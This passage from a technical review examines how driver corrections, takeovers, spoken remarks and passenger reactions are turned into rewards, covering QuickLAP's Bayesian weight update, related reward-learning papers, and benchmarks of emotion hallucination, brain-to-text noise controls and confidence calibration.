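where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the path's features, added up over time, and $\theta$ lists the feature weights. The car plans a path $\xi_R$ using its current estimate of the weights, and the driver changes it to $\xi_H$. The difference in features is $\Delta\Phi=\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)$. The researchers model the probability of the correction as

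$$P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,\theta)\approx\exp\big(\theta^\top\Delta\Phi-\lambda\lVert\xi_H-\xi_R\rVert^2\big).$$

A driver is more likely to make a correction the more it improves the path by their own weights, and less likely the more effort it takes, with $\lambda$ setting how much effort counts. In one of the road scenes, the simulated driver has weights of 40 for cones, 2.5 for lane position and 3 for puddles. By those weights, the turn in the table improves the path by $40\times0.20-2.5\times0.15-3\times0.10\approx7.3$. Someone who ignored cones and enjoyed driving through puddles would also gain from the turn, so a single turn can't distinguish the two drivers.

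Earlier work on physical corrections moved every weight in proportion to its feature change. With a prior variance of 1, the three weights would change by 0.20, −0.15 and −0.10.

QuickLAP calls GPT-4o twice before changing any weights. Both prompts contain the driver's words and the feature changes. In the first call, the model marks each feature as relevant ($r_i=1$) or irrelevant ($r_i=0$). In the second, it proposes a shift $\mu_i$ for each weight, with a confidence $m_i$ between 0 and 1. If the driver says "Stay away!", the model might mark both the cone and the puddle as relevant and propose small shifts with moderate confidence. "Stay away from the cones" should produce a large shift with high confidence for the cone alone.

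The relevance marks determine how freely each weight can move. The researchers assume in advance that the change in weight $i$ follows a bell curve centred on zero. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, is

$$\Lambda_i=\frac{1}{\alpha(r_i+\epsilon_{\text{prior}})}.$$

They set $\alpha=1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{prior}}=10^{-6}$. A relevant feature therefore has a precision of about 1. An irrelevant one has a precision of a million, which keeps its weight almost fixed.

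They treat the proposed shift as a noisy measurement of the change the driver wants. Its variance depends on the model's confidence:

$$\sigma_i^2=k^2\,\frac{(1-m_i)^2}{(\epsilon_{\text{var}}+m_i)^2},$$

where $k=1.2$ sets the scale and $\epsilon_{\text{var}}=0.001$ prevents division by zero. Higher confidence means lower variance.

Let $\delta_i$ be the change in weight $i$. Combining the correction, the prior and the language model's proposal gives

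$$\log P(\delta_i)=\delta_i\,\Delta\Phi_i-\frac{\Lambda_i\,\delta_i^2}{2}-\frac{(\mu_i-\delta_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The terms favour, in order, a move in the direction of the feature change, no move at all, and a move of exactly $\mu_i$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable change:

$$\delta_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2+1}.$$

### What misplaced confidence costs

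Take the cone, with a precision of 1 and a feature change of 0.2, and suppose the language model proposes a shift of 3. The result depends heavily on the variance:

| Language variance | Matching confidence | Part from the correction | Part from the proposed shift | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.79 | 0.02 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| 9 | about 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

At a confidence of 0.79, the driver's hand movement contributes less than 1% of the change, so the language model's interpretation of the words has almost entirely replaced the correction.

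If the right shift was 0.5, the confident update overshoots by 2.25, making the change 5.5 times as large as it should be. The cautious update is off by only 0.02, but this is partly luck. If the right shift had been 3, the cautious update would have fallen 2.5 short. The confidence therefore has to be accurate, because setting it too low also causes errors.

The researchers state this requirement openly, assuming that the proposed shift is "an unbiased estimate of the true preference change" and that the confidence scores "meaningfully reflect uncertainty". They didn't test what happens when the confidence is wrong, and they describe calibrating language models as an open challenge. Bias is a particular concern because further corrections don't average it out. If the model exaggerates the importance of cones every time, each new update adds to the error. The prompt does include the current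 weights, so the model could take into account that the weight on cones is already high.

Extreme confidence can also override the relevance marks. When confidence is exactly 1, the variance is zero, and the formula moves the weight by the full proposed shift even if the first call marked the feature as irrelevant.

As a safeguard described in the appendix, the program limits each proposed shift to five times the size of the feature change. In the example, this would reduce the shift from 3 to 1, and the confident update would be 0.93, which overshoots by 0.43 instead of 2.25. But if a driver says "slow down" while only turning the wheel, and the speed feature doesn't change, the limit prevents the program from adjusting the weight on speed.

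The formula also treats the proposed shift as evidence separate from the correction, although the language model's prompt already includes the feature changes. If the model just converts a large change in cone distance into a large shift for cones, the formula counts the same hand movement twice.

### Results with simulated drivers

The researchers first tested the method with a simulated driver, a program that planned paths using known weights and intervened four times per drive. It used six remarks, ranging from "Be careful." to "Steer clear of the cone." The error compares the direction of the learned weights with that of the true ones, ignoring their overall scale:

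| Road scene | Correction only | Correction with relevance marks | Full method | Reduction from correction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The abstract reports a reduction in error of over 70%, which holds for the two simpler scenes. Averaged over all four scenes, the error falls by 59%, from 0.514 to 0.209.

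Some of the improvement may come from larger steps. With the published settings, the correction-only method changes a relevant weight by the feature change, while a fully confident language model can change it by five times as much. The version with relevance marks also takes the smaller steps, and it improved only slightly in the two busier scenes. Giving the correction-only method a larger step size would help show how much the interpretation contributes.

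In the four-lane scene, a version that used only the language model's shifts did as well as the full method, with an error of 0.202 against 0.206. It also matched the full method in a simulated robot-arm task (0.043 against 0.044, compared with 0.102 for corrections alone). But the language model in this version still received the feature changes in its prompt, so it could use the correction even though the update formula didn't.

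During development, the researchers also withheld the feature changes and current weights, so the model had to interpret words like "Careful!" without knowing what the driver had done with the wheel. The error was clearly higher than with the full method in both the driving and robot-arm tests, though the appendix presents these results only in charts and words. The language model therefore needs information about the correction, but in simulation a few numbers in the prompt can provide most of the benefit.

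Even "Be careful." gave an average error of 0.277, compared with 0.167 for the most specific remark and 0.514 for corrections alone. This is encouraging for reactions that come with few or no words, since "Be careful." doesn't identify a feature. But the simulated driver's weights follow common sense, such as that hitting a cone is worse than driving through a puddle, and a language model can supply that without the correction. Testing a driver who minds puddles more than cones would help distinguish the effect of the correction from that of the model's prior assumptions. Giving the model the corrections without any remark would also be useful, but the researchers don't report doing this.

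### People who speak loosely

In the main user study, 15 non-experts drove a simulated car with a gaming steering wheel. Before each round, the researchers showed them the driving behaviour to teach. This provided ground truth, but it meant the participants were acting out an assigned preference.

Here the full method had significantly lower error than the version using only the language model's shifts (p = 0.015) and than corrections alone (p = 0.040). Participants ranked it above both and found it easier to understand than corrections alone. They didn't find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

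The study was fairly small for comparing three methods across three road scenes. Each participant tried every method, but in a different scene each time, so only about five people would have used each method in each scene. The researchers balanced the order and the pairings, which should prevent any method from having a systematic advantage, but chance could still affect the results a lot.

The results probably differ from simulation because real drivers speak more loosely. The simulated remarks were nearly all about avoiding an obstacle, while participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond clearly to a single feature. The driver might want to avoid a cone, leave room for another car, or simply be in that lane.

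If the language model responds with low confidence, the version that relies on the model's shifts learns almost nothing from the remark, but the full method can still learn from the correction. In the earlier example, as confidence falls to zero, the change in the cone's weight approaches 0.2, which is what the correction alone would produce. Keeping the measured feature changes in the formula thus preserves information that is missing from the language model's answer.

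This fallback works only for features that the language model marked as relevant in the first call. If the instruction is "move to the right lane" and the model marks only lane position, the weight on cones does not change, however firmly the driver steers away from one. The feature changes also omit the timing of the correction, which helped reveal people's goals in the block-placing study by Wang and colleagues.

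Words can also make up for a mistaken correction. One participant said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. If the distance feature fell by 0.1, learning from the wheel alone would lower the weight on avoiding obstacles by 0.1. With the words taken into account, a confident shift, limited to 0.5, would instead raise it by about 0.45. Another participant pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coin. These are individual cases, and the researchers list a proper test of contradictory input as future work.

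The method also took about three to six seconds to record a remark, transcribe it and make both calls. That is soon enough to change how the car passes the next cone, but usually too late for the current one.

### Marking what matters in a demonstration

QuickLAP's relevance marks resemble those in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), which uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward from whole demonstrations. The paper studies a robot arm carrying a mug past a person and a laptop. The robot's state consists of 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the person and the laptop, and a language model marks which of them matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop".

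The simplest way to use the marks is to delete everything the model considers irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues use a softer approach. They add random noise to each supposedly irrelevant number and penalise the reward model if its output changes:

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-z_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big|.$$

Here $s$ is a state in the demonstration, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $z_j$ is 1 if the language model marked number $j$ as relevant. The state $s^{(j)}$ is $s$ with noise added to number $j$. Training combines this penalty with the usual aim of explaining the demonstrations, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark.

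The marks do contain errors, especially after vague instructions such as "Stay away" or just "Table". In a second step, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrites the instruction more clearly. The table shows how many of the marked numbers were relevant (precision) and how many relevant numbers the model marked (recall):

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
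| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then rewritten | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Rewriting removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones. The model found the intended instruction 76.4% of the time, even though it could list several candidates and each test involved only one preference. It listed 1.12 candidates on average, so it usually committed to a single reading despite being wrong in nearly a quarter of cases. For training, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of rewriting, which probably makes the later results somewhat optimistic.

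When the language model supplied the marks, deleting the unmarked numbers worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, but the softer penalty stayed reliable. A comparison method that received the instruction but no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

These results give some reason to worry about QuickLAP's nearly frozen weights, which are closer to deletion than to a soft penalty. The comparison isn't exact, because QuickLAP marks the features again at every correction, so it can recover from a mistake at the next correction.

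Most of the demonstrators in this work were simulated. The researchers generated their paths by randomly disturbing the shortest route and assigned their preferences by formula. They also had two human experts guide a real robot arm through 1,200 demonstrations, again following assigned preferences. With these human demonstrations, the loss from choosing a worse path than the best available was 44.8% lower with the language model's marks than with no marks, and 59.4% lower with perfect marks. Errors in the language model's marks therefore removed about a quarter of the possible improvement.

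### Reward code that has to fit the behaviour

Relevance marks can be wrong, and nothing in the method detects the error. By contrast, *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the reward as Python code and then checks the code against demonstrations. Good code gives high scores to states from the demonstrations and low scores to other states. When code fails this check, the language model receives the incorrectly scored states with their scores and writes a new version. The program keeps the best versions and repeats the process, using about 2,000 calls per task in the simulated walking experiments.

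The demonstrations came from a program that optimally solves a set of maze-like tasks and, in another test, from people using a phone's clock app, so none of them involved driving.

Eight demonstrations per maze task were enough for the language model to write reward code that perfectly distinguished them from the other behaviour. However, the code wasn't always a good reward to train on. In a task that involved opening a matching door, a policy trained on the code succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on the true reward. The two were about equal on most of the other tasks shown. Sapora and colleagues found that a correct reward can still give too little guidance along the way, and that asking the language model to add intermediate rewards can help.

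How good the check is also depends on the behaviour used for comparison. The negative examples in the mazes came from an untrained agent. Those for the clock tasks came mostly from people using other apps, so code that merely recognised the clock app could separate them from the positive examples quite well. The researchers therefore also ran a stronger test, in which they trained agents on the code and measured whether they completed the clock tasks.

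A driver's corrections could be checked in a similar way, since a reward should score the corrected path above the original one. This wouldn't resolve the ambiguity by itself, because code that rewards driving close to puddles would also pass the check for the turn at the start of this section, which brought the car closer to a puddle. Only further corrections with the cone and the puddle in different positions would expose the mistake.

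Code also works less well when the state consists of many numbers. On a simulated humanoid, the method scored between 5,800 and 5,900, while an older method that used a neural network reached about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers written as text. Raw pulse or steering data would probably cause the same problem.

### Takeovers and their labels

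On real roads, drivers often correct an automated system through a takeover, in which the driver brakes or steers and the system switches off. The driving model can then be given a language label that describes what it should have done. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such labels to takeovers in a simulator. Their driving model first writes a short description of its next action, then uses that description to choose the path and speed.

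The "driver" who takes over is an expert program with complete information about the simulated traffic. It intervenes when the model fails to slow down behind another car, is about to crash, or gets stuck. The labels come from the program's own logic, and the researchers made them more urgent according to what triggered the takeover. For example, "Decelerate to stay behind" another vehicle became "Stop now to avoid a collision". They also applied these labels to the second before the takeover, when the expert had not yet acted. The table shows the effect of adding each part in turn:

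| Training | Driving score | Routes without a violation | Average time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Takeovers with the original labels | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| More urgent labels | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Labels for the second before | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Practice in reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Rewording the labels made little difference, but extending them back by one second raised the average time to collision, a measure of the safety margin, by 0.46 seconds. The reward in the final step penalises collisions and distance from the expert's path, and it contains no language.

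These labels are more reliable than a language model's interpretation of a human driver would be, because the program records exactly why it took over and a human driver doesn't. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, had a person wearing a virtual-reality headset take over from the driving model in a simulator. They paired the person's action with the model's at each takeover, labeled the person's as preferred, and trained the model on these pairs. The pairs don't include a reason for the takeover, so there is no risk of recording the wrong one. Training on them assumes that the person's action was better, which is reasonable here because the researchers replayed scenes in which the model had already crashed or got stuck.

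The assumption is weaker on public roads. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people driving cars with assistance systems. They kept only 6,206 for their main analysis, after removing takeovers made while turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, and ones they couldn't interpret. A translation layer that treated every takeover as a complaint would penalise the car for many ordinary manoeuvres.

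The timing of takeovers makes the labels even harder to assign. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. In another analysis, Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. A program that looked for the most dangerous moment would therefore often find it after the driver had taken control, and might penalise the driver's response instead of the car's approach.

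Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how people brake after taking over and applied it to the driving just before the takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining distance, than the model predicted. A translation layer could measure this difference before attributing a takeover to following too closely.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, trained a driving model on 11,162 takeovers by real drivers and safety testers in three Chinese cities, without any language labels. Because people often intervene too late or unnecessarily, the researchers added versions of each correction that began up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and alternatives based on the car's own plans. A separate model learned to score these paths. It replaced the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover only when another path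 scored clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases.

They tested the models in 587 reconstructed traffic scenes. The original model succeeded in 70.87% of them, a model that copied the drivers in 75.30%, and the model trained on the selected paths in 81.60%. In another comparison, they always labeled the driver's path as the better one in the scorer's training pairs, and success fell from 81.39% to 76.31%. Always favoring the human's action evidently discards some good driving by the car. The other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car, so success rates may differ on real roads.

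A language model would also have trouble identifying the causes of these takeovers. About 36% of the raw logs involved navigation problems, such as a missed right turn. If the prompt described the surrounding traffic but omitted the planned route, the model might attribute a takeover caused by a missed turn to a nearby cyclist.

If the car asks the driver for the reason, it still has to interpret the answer. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a driver who glances at the road and replies "I'm ready" when the car asks for attention. She may have understood the situation or may just be complying. The question also changes where she looks and takes up attention she may need for driving. Feng recommends recording what the system asked and when it stayed silent, so that researchers can separate spontaneous reactions from prompted ones.

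## Explanations more confident than their evidence

A language model that blames a takeover on a nearby cyclist, when the car had really missed a turn, may write just as clearly as one that gets the cause right. The same applies to a passenger's reaction. Suppose a model views a recording of the sharp lane change and writes, "Her eyebrows shot up and she grabbed the door handle. The sudden move frightened her." This account could go wrong in three ways:

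- It could contain an invented cue. Perhaps both her hands stayed in her lap.
- It could draw an unsupported inference from a real cue. Her eyebrows did go up, but she was reading a message on her phone.
- It could be independent of the signal. The model might write the same two sentences about any passenger after any sharp lane change.

Someone who watched the video again would notice an invented cue but might miss an unsupported inference, because every visible detail in the text may be right. If the model doesn't use the signal and describes every passenger the same way, its text can still be accurate for a passenger who happens to react that way.

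### Splitting an interpretation into claims

Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measure invented cues and unsupported inferences separately. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which accept pictures or sound as well as text.) A language model splits an interpretation into claims small enough to check and sorts them into six kinds. A judge, which is also a model, then compares each claim with the recording and labels it as supported or unsupported. The *Emotion Hallucination Rate* is the unsupported share:

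$$\text{EHR}_s=\frac{\text{unsupported claims of kind } s}{\text{all claims of kind } s}.$$

For the lane-change passenger, the six kinds might look like this:

| Kind | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Perception | Her eyebrows rose |
| Action | Perception | She grabbed the door handle |
| Audio | Perception | Her voice went up |
| Instinct | Psychology | She seems tense |
| Logic | Psychology | A raised voice just after the swerve suggests alarm |
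| Conclusion | Psychology | The lane change frightened her |

Zeng and colleagues tested 19 models on 532 emotional video clips. These are some of the results, as percentages of claims without support:

| Model | Perception | Psychology | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 6.1 | 18.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.7 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.4 | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
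| AffectGPT | 48.7 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| R1-Omni | 42.2 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Otter | 48.5 | 38.7 | 42.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B mostly described what was in the clip, but nearly a fifth of its psychological claims lacked support. Its three rates together imply that psychological claims made up about 73% of all its claims and about 90% of the unsupported ones, so better vision would remove only a small part of its errors.

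In 10 of the 19 models, however, claims about perception were the less reliable group. These 10 include AffectGPT and R1-Omni, two models trained specifically on emotion. More than half of AffectGPT's claims about body movements and voices had no support in the recording.

The overall rates aren't fully comparable because some models had a harder task. Gemini received sound, and 27.6% of its claims about voices were unsupported, compared with 7.0% of its claims about facial expressions. The Qwen3-VL models received no sound, so claims about voices could not count against them. GPT-4o received only ten frames per clip.

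The rate also ignores omissions, so a model that misses a wince gets no penalty. A model could also lower its rate by adding easy remarks about the setting, if those remarks counted as claims. Vague claims are also less likely to be marked wrong. For example, "relaxed body language", which GPT-4o kept repeating in the sign-language study, is hard to refute for almost any clip.

### How one error leads to another

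In the three models that Zeng and colleagues examined more closely, errors concentrated in pairs of emotion words that often occur together. For example, a model that has described someone as angry may add that the person is hostile, because the two words often appear near each other in text. The recording may support only the first word or neither.

Perceptual mistakes also tended to carry over into later reasoning. In a clip of a woman apologising to a man, R1-Omni described raised eyebrows, widened eyes and an aggressive tone, and inferred anger. After a correction procedure, it described a lowered gaze and a falling tone, and inferred sadness, which Zeng and colleagues consider correct. Each account is coherent, so a reader without the video would have little reason to prefer either.

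Even when the judge accepted a model's logic, the conclusion was unsupported 12.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni, 21.3% for AffectGPT and 53.4% for R1-Omni. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on emotion may have weakened the connection between the reasoning and the conclusion. R1-Omni is also by far the smallest of the three, which could explain part of the gap.

The correction procedure checks each sentence as the model writes it. If a claim fails, the program makes the words behind it less likely, has the model rewrite the sentence up to three times, and keeps the best version. This lowered AffectGPT's overall rate from 32.4% to 23.5%. The same evaluator guided the rewriting and scored the result, so some of the improvement may come from overfitting to that evaluator. A separate score for naming the right emotions rose by less, from 52.2 to 55.2.

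In one example, AffectGPT described a trembling voice and inferred pride. The corrected version described a calm voice and gave the specific emotion as undetermined. Zeng and colleagues list such caution as a limitation, but it seems preferable for a reward, since a pipeline can skip an undetermined reaction but would train on an invented one.

### Models that judge models

The whole measure depends on the judges, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3. To test them, Zeng and colleagues had three human experts rate 100 randomly chosen cases. The automatic scores correlated with the experts' at 0.84, and agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.77, which is good for a subjective task.

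The five models with the lowest overall rates all belong to the Qwen family, and one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, was itself a judge. They may be the best models in the test, but a judge that misreads a certain kind of smile will probably accept the same misreading from a related model. Calculating agreement with the experts separately for Qwen and for other models would help distinguish the two explanations. The experts judged what the recording supports, which can differ from what the person in it felt.

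Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EmotionHallucer*, ask questions with fixed answers so that they don't need a model to judge the responses. Their 2,742 questions come in pairs, with one question describing the material correctly and the other containing a deliberate falsehood. A model gets credit only if it answers yes to the first and no to the second, so random guessing would earn 25%.

Some of the benchmark's questions test textbook knowledge of emotion, and others concern real texts, pictures, voices and videos. It also separates invented or misread cues from wrong interpretations of correct cues. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of errors in video models, gives the example of a model that calls a neutral face "excited" because the voice is upbeat.

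Gemini-2.5-Flash did best among the models that could handle every type of material, getting 45.1% of pairs correct. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 18.7% and Emotion-LLaMA 15.4%. Both are below chance, which is possible because a model that always answers yes gets half the individual questions right but none of the pairs. Emotion-LLaMA tended to answer yes, accepting 73% of the correct descriptions and about 67% of the false ones.

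Most of the 38 models did better on textbook knowledge than on real material. On the perception questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash got 33.4% of pairs right, not far above guessing. A model can write knowledgeably about how fear works but be unable to tell whether a particular person is afraid. The models tested are from 2025, and the strongest current ones may do considerably better.

### Grammatical sentences from random noise

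Neither benchmark tests whether a model would have written the same thing without the recording. The clearest tests of this come from research on turning brain activity into text. In the usual experiment, people read sentences while electrodes on the scalp record their brain activity, and a system tries to write out each sentence from the recording. This resembles a translation layer because the signal is weak and a language model supplies the grammar, though the readers aren't reacting to a machine. Researchers also know exactly which sentence each person read, whereas they rarely have such a clear record of what someone felt.

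Many early systems seemed to work because they received the correct preceding words during testing. After "The US president", a language model can guess "Washington" without any brain signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, removed this help and then replaced the recordings with random noise:

| System | Input | Content words recovered | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | Recording | 2.04% | The same sentence every time |
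| Older system | Noise | 2.04% | The same sentence every time |
| GLIM | Recording | 1.24% | Fluent, often from a template |
| GLIM | Noise | 0.56% | Still fluent |
| SemKey | Recording | 2.71% | Fluent and varied |
| SemKey | Noise | 0.04% | Gibberish |

GLIM, a 2025 system, kept writing grammatical sentences, such as ones beginning "He was", when its input was pure noise. Wang and colleagues built SemKey to depend more strictly on the recording. It first predicts the sentence's topic, sentiment, length and unpredictability from the recording, then makes the language model draw on the recording for each word.

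GLIM did use some information from the brain recordings. With real recordings, its output was closest to the right sentence among 24 candidates in 10.7% of trials, compared with 4.2% by chance. SemKey scored 16.2%. The texts were film reviews and factual passages, and if these were equally common, a system that recognised only the type of text would score about 8.3%. So GLIM may have picked up little beyond the type of text, while SemKey probably picked up more.

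Standard scores hid the difference. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a text shares with the correct one. When Wang and colleagues compared each output with the original sentence alone, the older system, which wrote the same sentence for everybody, scored 11.9, higher than GLIM (7.8) and SemKey (9.0). An evaluation of written critiques could fail in the same way if it rewarded overlap with typical phrases such as "the passenger seems uncomfortable".

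### Signs of real dependence on the signal

A system may fail on random noise because the input is unusual, even if it doesn't make good use of real recordings. Zhou and Liu (2026) ran a less disruptive test in *EEGHyena2*. Their decoder scores possible words and parts of speech from brain activity, and a language model helps choose among them. They replaced those scores with averages from the training data and left everything else the same. A measure of matching words in the right order fell from 10.5% to 7.9% (95% interval for the drop: 1.2 to 4.0 points). The specific content of the recording therefore improved the score, but about three quarters of the score remained without it.

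A language model given only the first word and a target length scored 20.8 on the simplest version of BLEU, against 21.4 for the full decoder, and did better than the decoder on several other measures. Beyond the first word, every method recovered fewer than 3% of the content words.

A finished sentence can hide how uncertain the decoder was. In one example, a person read a film review that included the words "achieves", "ultimate" and "comedy". The decoder's top candidates included "unwatchable", "shapeless" and "unimaginative", each only 1.3 to 1.6 times as probable as a word picked at random from a list of 23,890. The output still reads like a plausible review.

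Zhou and Liu suggest that the recordings mainly carry information about the reader, the task and the type of text. A simple classifier identified which of 30 people was reading with 90.5% accuracy, but distinguished content words from function words with only 51.8% accuracy, against 50% for chance. A critique of a car ride could likewise depend on the signal for the wrong reason. If the critique changes between passengers but not between manoeuvres, it describes the passenger's usual manner and carries no information about the lane change.

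*Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect from trying to recover less from the brain signal. The system picks about five keywords from a list of 100, and a language model builds a sentence around them. The researchers then compare that sentence with a collection of 300 to 400 sentences. The original was among the five closest matches 67.6% of the time with keywords from brain recordings, 12.3% with random keywords and 91.2% with the true ones. Random keywords still produced grammatical sentences, so only comparison with the original showed that they were wrong.

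Using a closed collection of sentences makes the task easier than it sounds. The language model received five similar sentences from a set that included the correct one, and could copy it. Without those sentences or instructions to plan the answer, accuracy was 38.2%. Random keywords also did much better than the 1% to 2% expected from choosing five sentences blindly, which suggests that something besides the recording helped. Still, decoded keywords did far better than random ones, which is evidence that the results depend on the recording. The keywords can also be inspected before the language model turns them into a sentence.

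Such controls are older than today's language models. *Brain-to-text*, a study of spoken phrases using electrodes on the surface of the brain, shifted the recordings by half their length but left the labels in place. The shifted data kept the normal properties of brain activity and no longer matched the words. In their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish successful text generation from evidence of reliable communication.

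### How errors add up

An explanation usually makes several claims, and it can be wrong if any of them is. Suppose it makes five, each with an 85% chance of being right, which is about the overall rate for Qwen3-VL-8B. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.85^5\approx0.44.$$

More than half of such explanations would contain at least one error. If 42.2% of claims were unsupported, as with Otter, only about 6% of the explanations would be free of errors.

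Errors in an explanation are usually linked, though, because later claims build on earlier ones. Suppose the first claim is right 85% of the time. When it is right, each of the other four is right 95% of the time, and when it is wrong, each is right only about 28% of the time. Every claim is still right 85% of the time overall, but the chance that all five are right rises to

$$0.85\times0.95^4\approx0.69.$$

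When errors are linked, more explanations are entirely correct, but the flawed ones contain more errors. If the model gets the first claim wrong, about three of the other four will also be wrong. If errors were perfectly linked, 85% of explanations would be entirely right and 15% entirely wrong. The average is 0.75 errors per explanation however strongly the errors are linked.

Readers will be too confident in an explanation if they count several claims based on the same observation as separate evidence. For example, an explanation might read, "Her eyebrows rose, she looked tense, and the lane change frightened her." If the tension and fear were both inferred from her eyebrows, the explanation contains only one piece of evidence that she disliked the manoeuvre.

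### Confidence in numbers and in words

A model's confidence could help if it were lower when the model is wrong. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) tested this for emotion judgements about written scenes. Six openly available models assigned their answers average probabilities of 0.92 to 0.998, but were right only 71% to 84% of the time. Yet several of the same models were underconfident when asked to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

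This is consistent with *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, where probabilities agreed with experts better than written ratings did. Probabilities can rank faces correctly even if they are all too high. Developers can use them uncorrected if they only need a ranking, but need to correct them first if the reward uses the actual values, as the one from decoded brain errors does.

Emotion classifiers that produce no written explanation can also be overconfident. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) describes one whose confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. *UEmo-D1* (2026) reports that a newer model's confidence generally matched its accuracy well, especially for facial expressions at confidence levels above 0.5, but deviated more below that level. A translation layer would probably most need reliable confidence scores in these low-confidence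 cases.

Language models tend to state higher confidence when they are more accurate, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that their stated confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the task. A model may therefore state nearly the same confidence for an ambiguous half-smile as for a scream. Ordinary chat models also rounded their confidence to a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of answers, though rounding alone does little harm.

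Developers can train a model to state how confident it is. *EmoCaliber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that names the emotion in a picture. The confidence levels used in training depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct emotion. If the correct answer was amusement, a mistaken "contentment" got a higher level than a mistaken "anger". This is sensible for a reward, because confusing two pleasant feelings matters less than confusing pleasure with anger. But it means that a level of 0.8 partly reflects closeness in meaning and isn't simply an 80% chance of being right. The results also may not carry over to people reacting to a machine, because the pictures show scenes that evoke feelings in viewers.

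Wording is a poor substitute for a numerical confidence estimate. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that, among answers expressing complete or nearly complete certainty, 15% of GPT-4o's were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama models. The Llama models' cautiously worded answers were about as accurate as their confident ones, so tone would have given a reader little help in judging which answers were right.

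### Why a readable account reassures

Someone who reviews a reward pipeline will probably read a sample of its explanations. Whether good writing should increase the reviewer's trust depends on how often the system writes well with and without a usable signal. Call an explanation grounded if it depends on the recording in the right way. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{grounded}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{ungrounded}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{grounded})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{ungrounded})}\times\frac{P(\text{grounded})}{P(\text{ungrounded})}.$$

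GLIM produces fluent text from both recordings and noise, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and its fluency shouldn't change the reviewer's opinion. SemKey produces gibberish from noise, so a fluent sentence from it shows that the input wasn't noise, but the sentence could still come from the right kind of signal at the wrong moment. General-purpose language models write well about almost anything, so they are probably closer to GLIM in this respect.

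A model can write a plausible account of a person's reaction from general knowledge alone, and a reviewer with similar expectations may take the agreement as confirmation. For example, if a passenger enjoyed a car's swerve but the model plausibly described her reaction as fear, the reviewer would find the error especially hard to recognise.

### When the explanation trains the system

In some pipelines the explanation is also the training critique, so its errors affect the policy directly. The advice "signal earlier and take longer over the move" depends on a cue (the passenger's grip on the door handle) and on inferences about what the passenger felt, what caused the feeling and what would fix it. If the grip never happened, the advice may have no basis, but the car's policy will still be trained on it.

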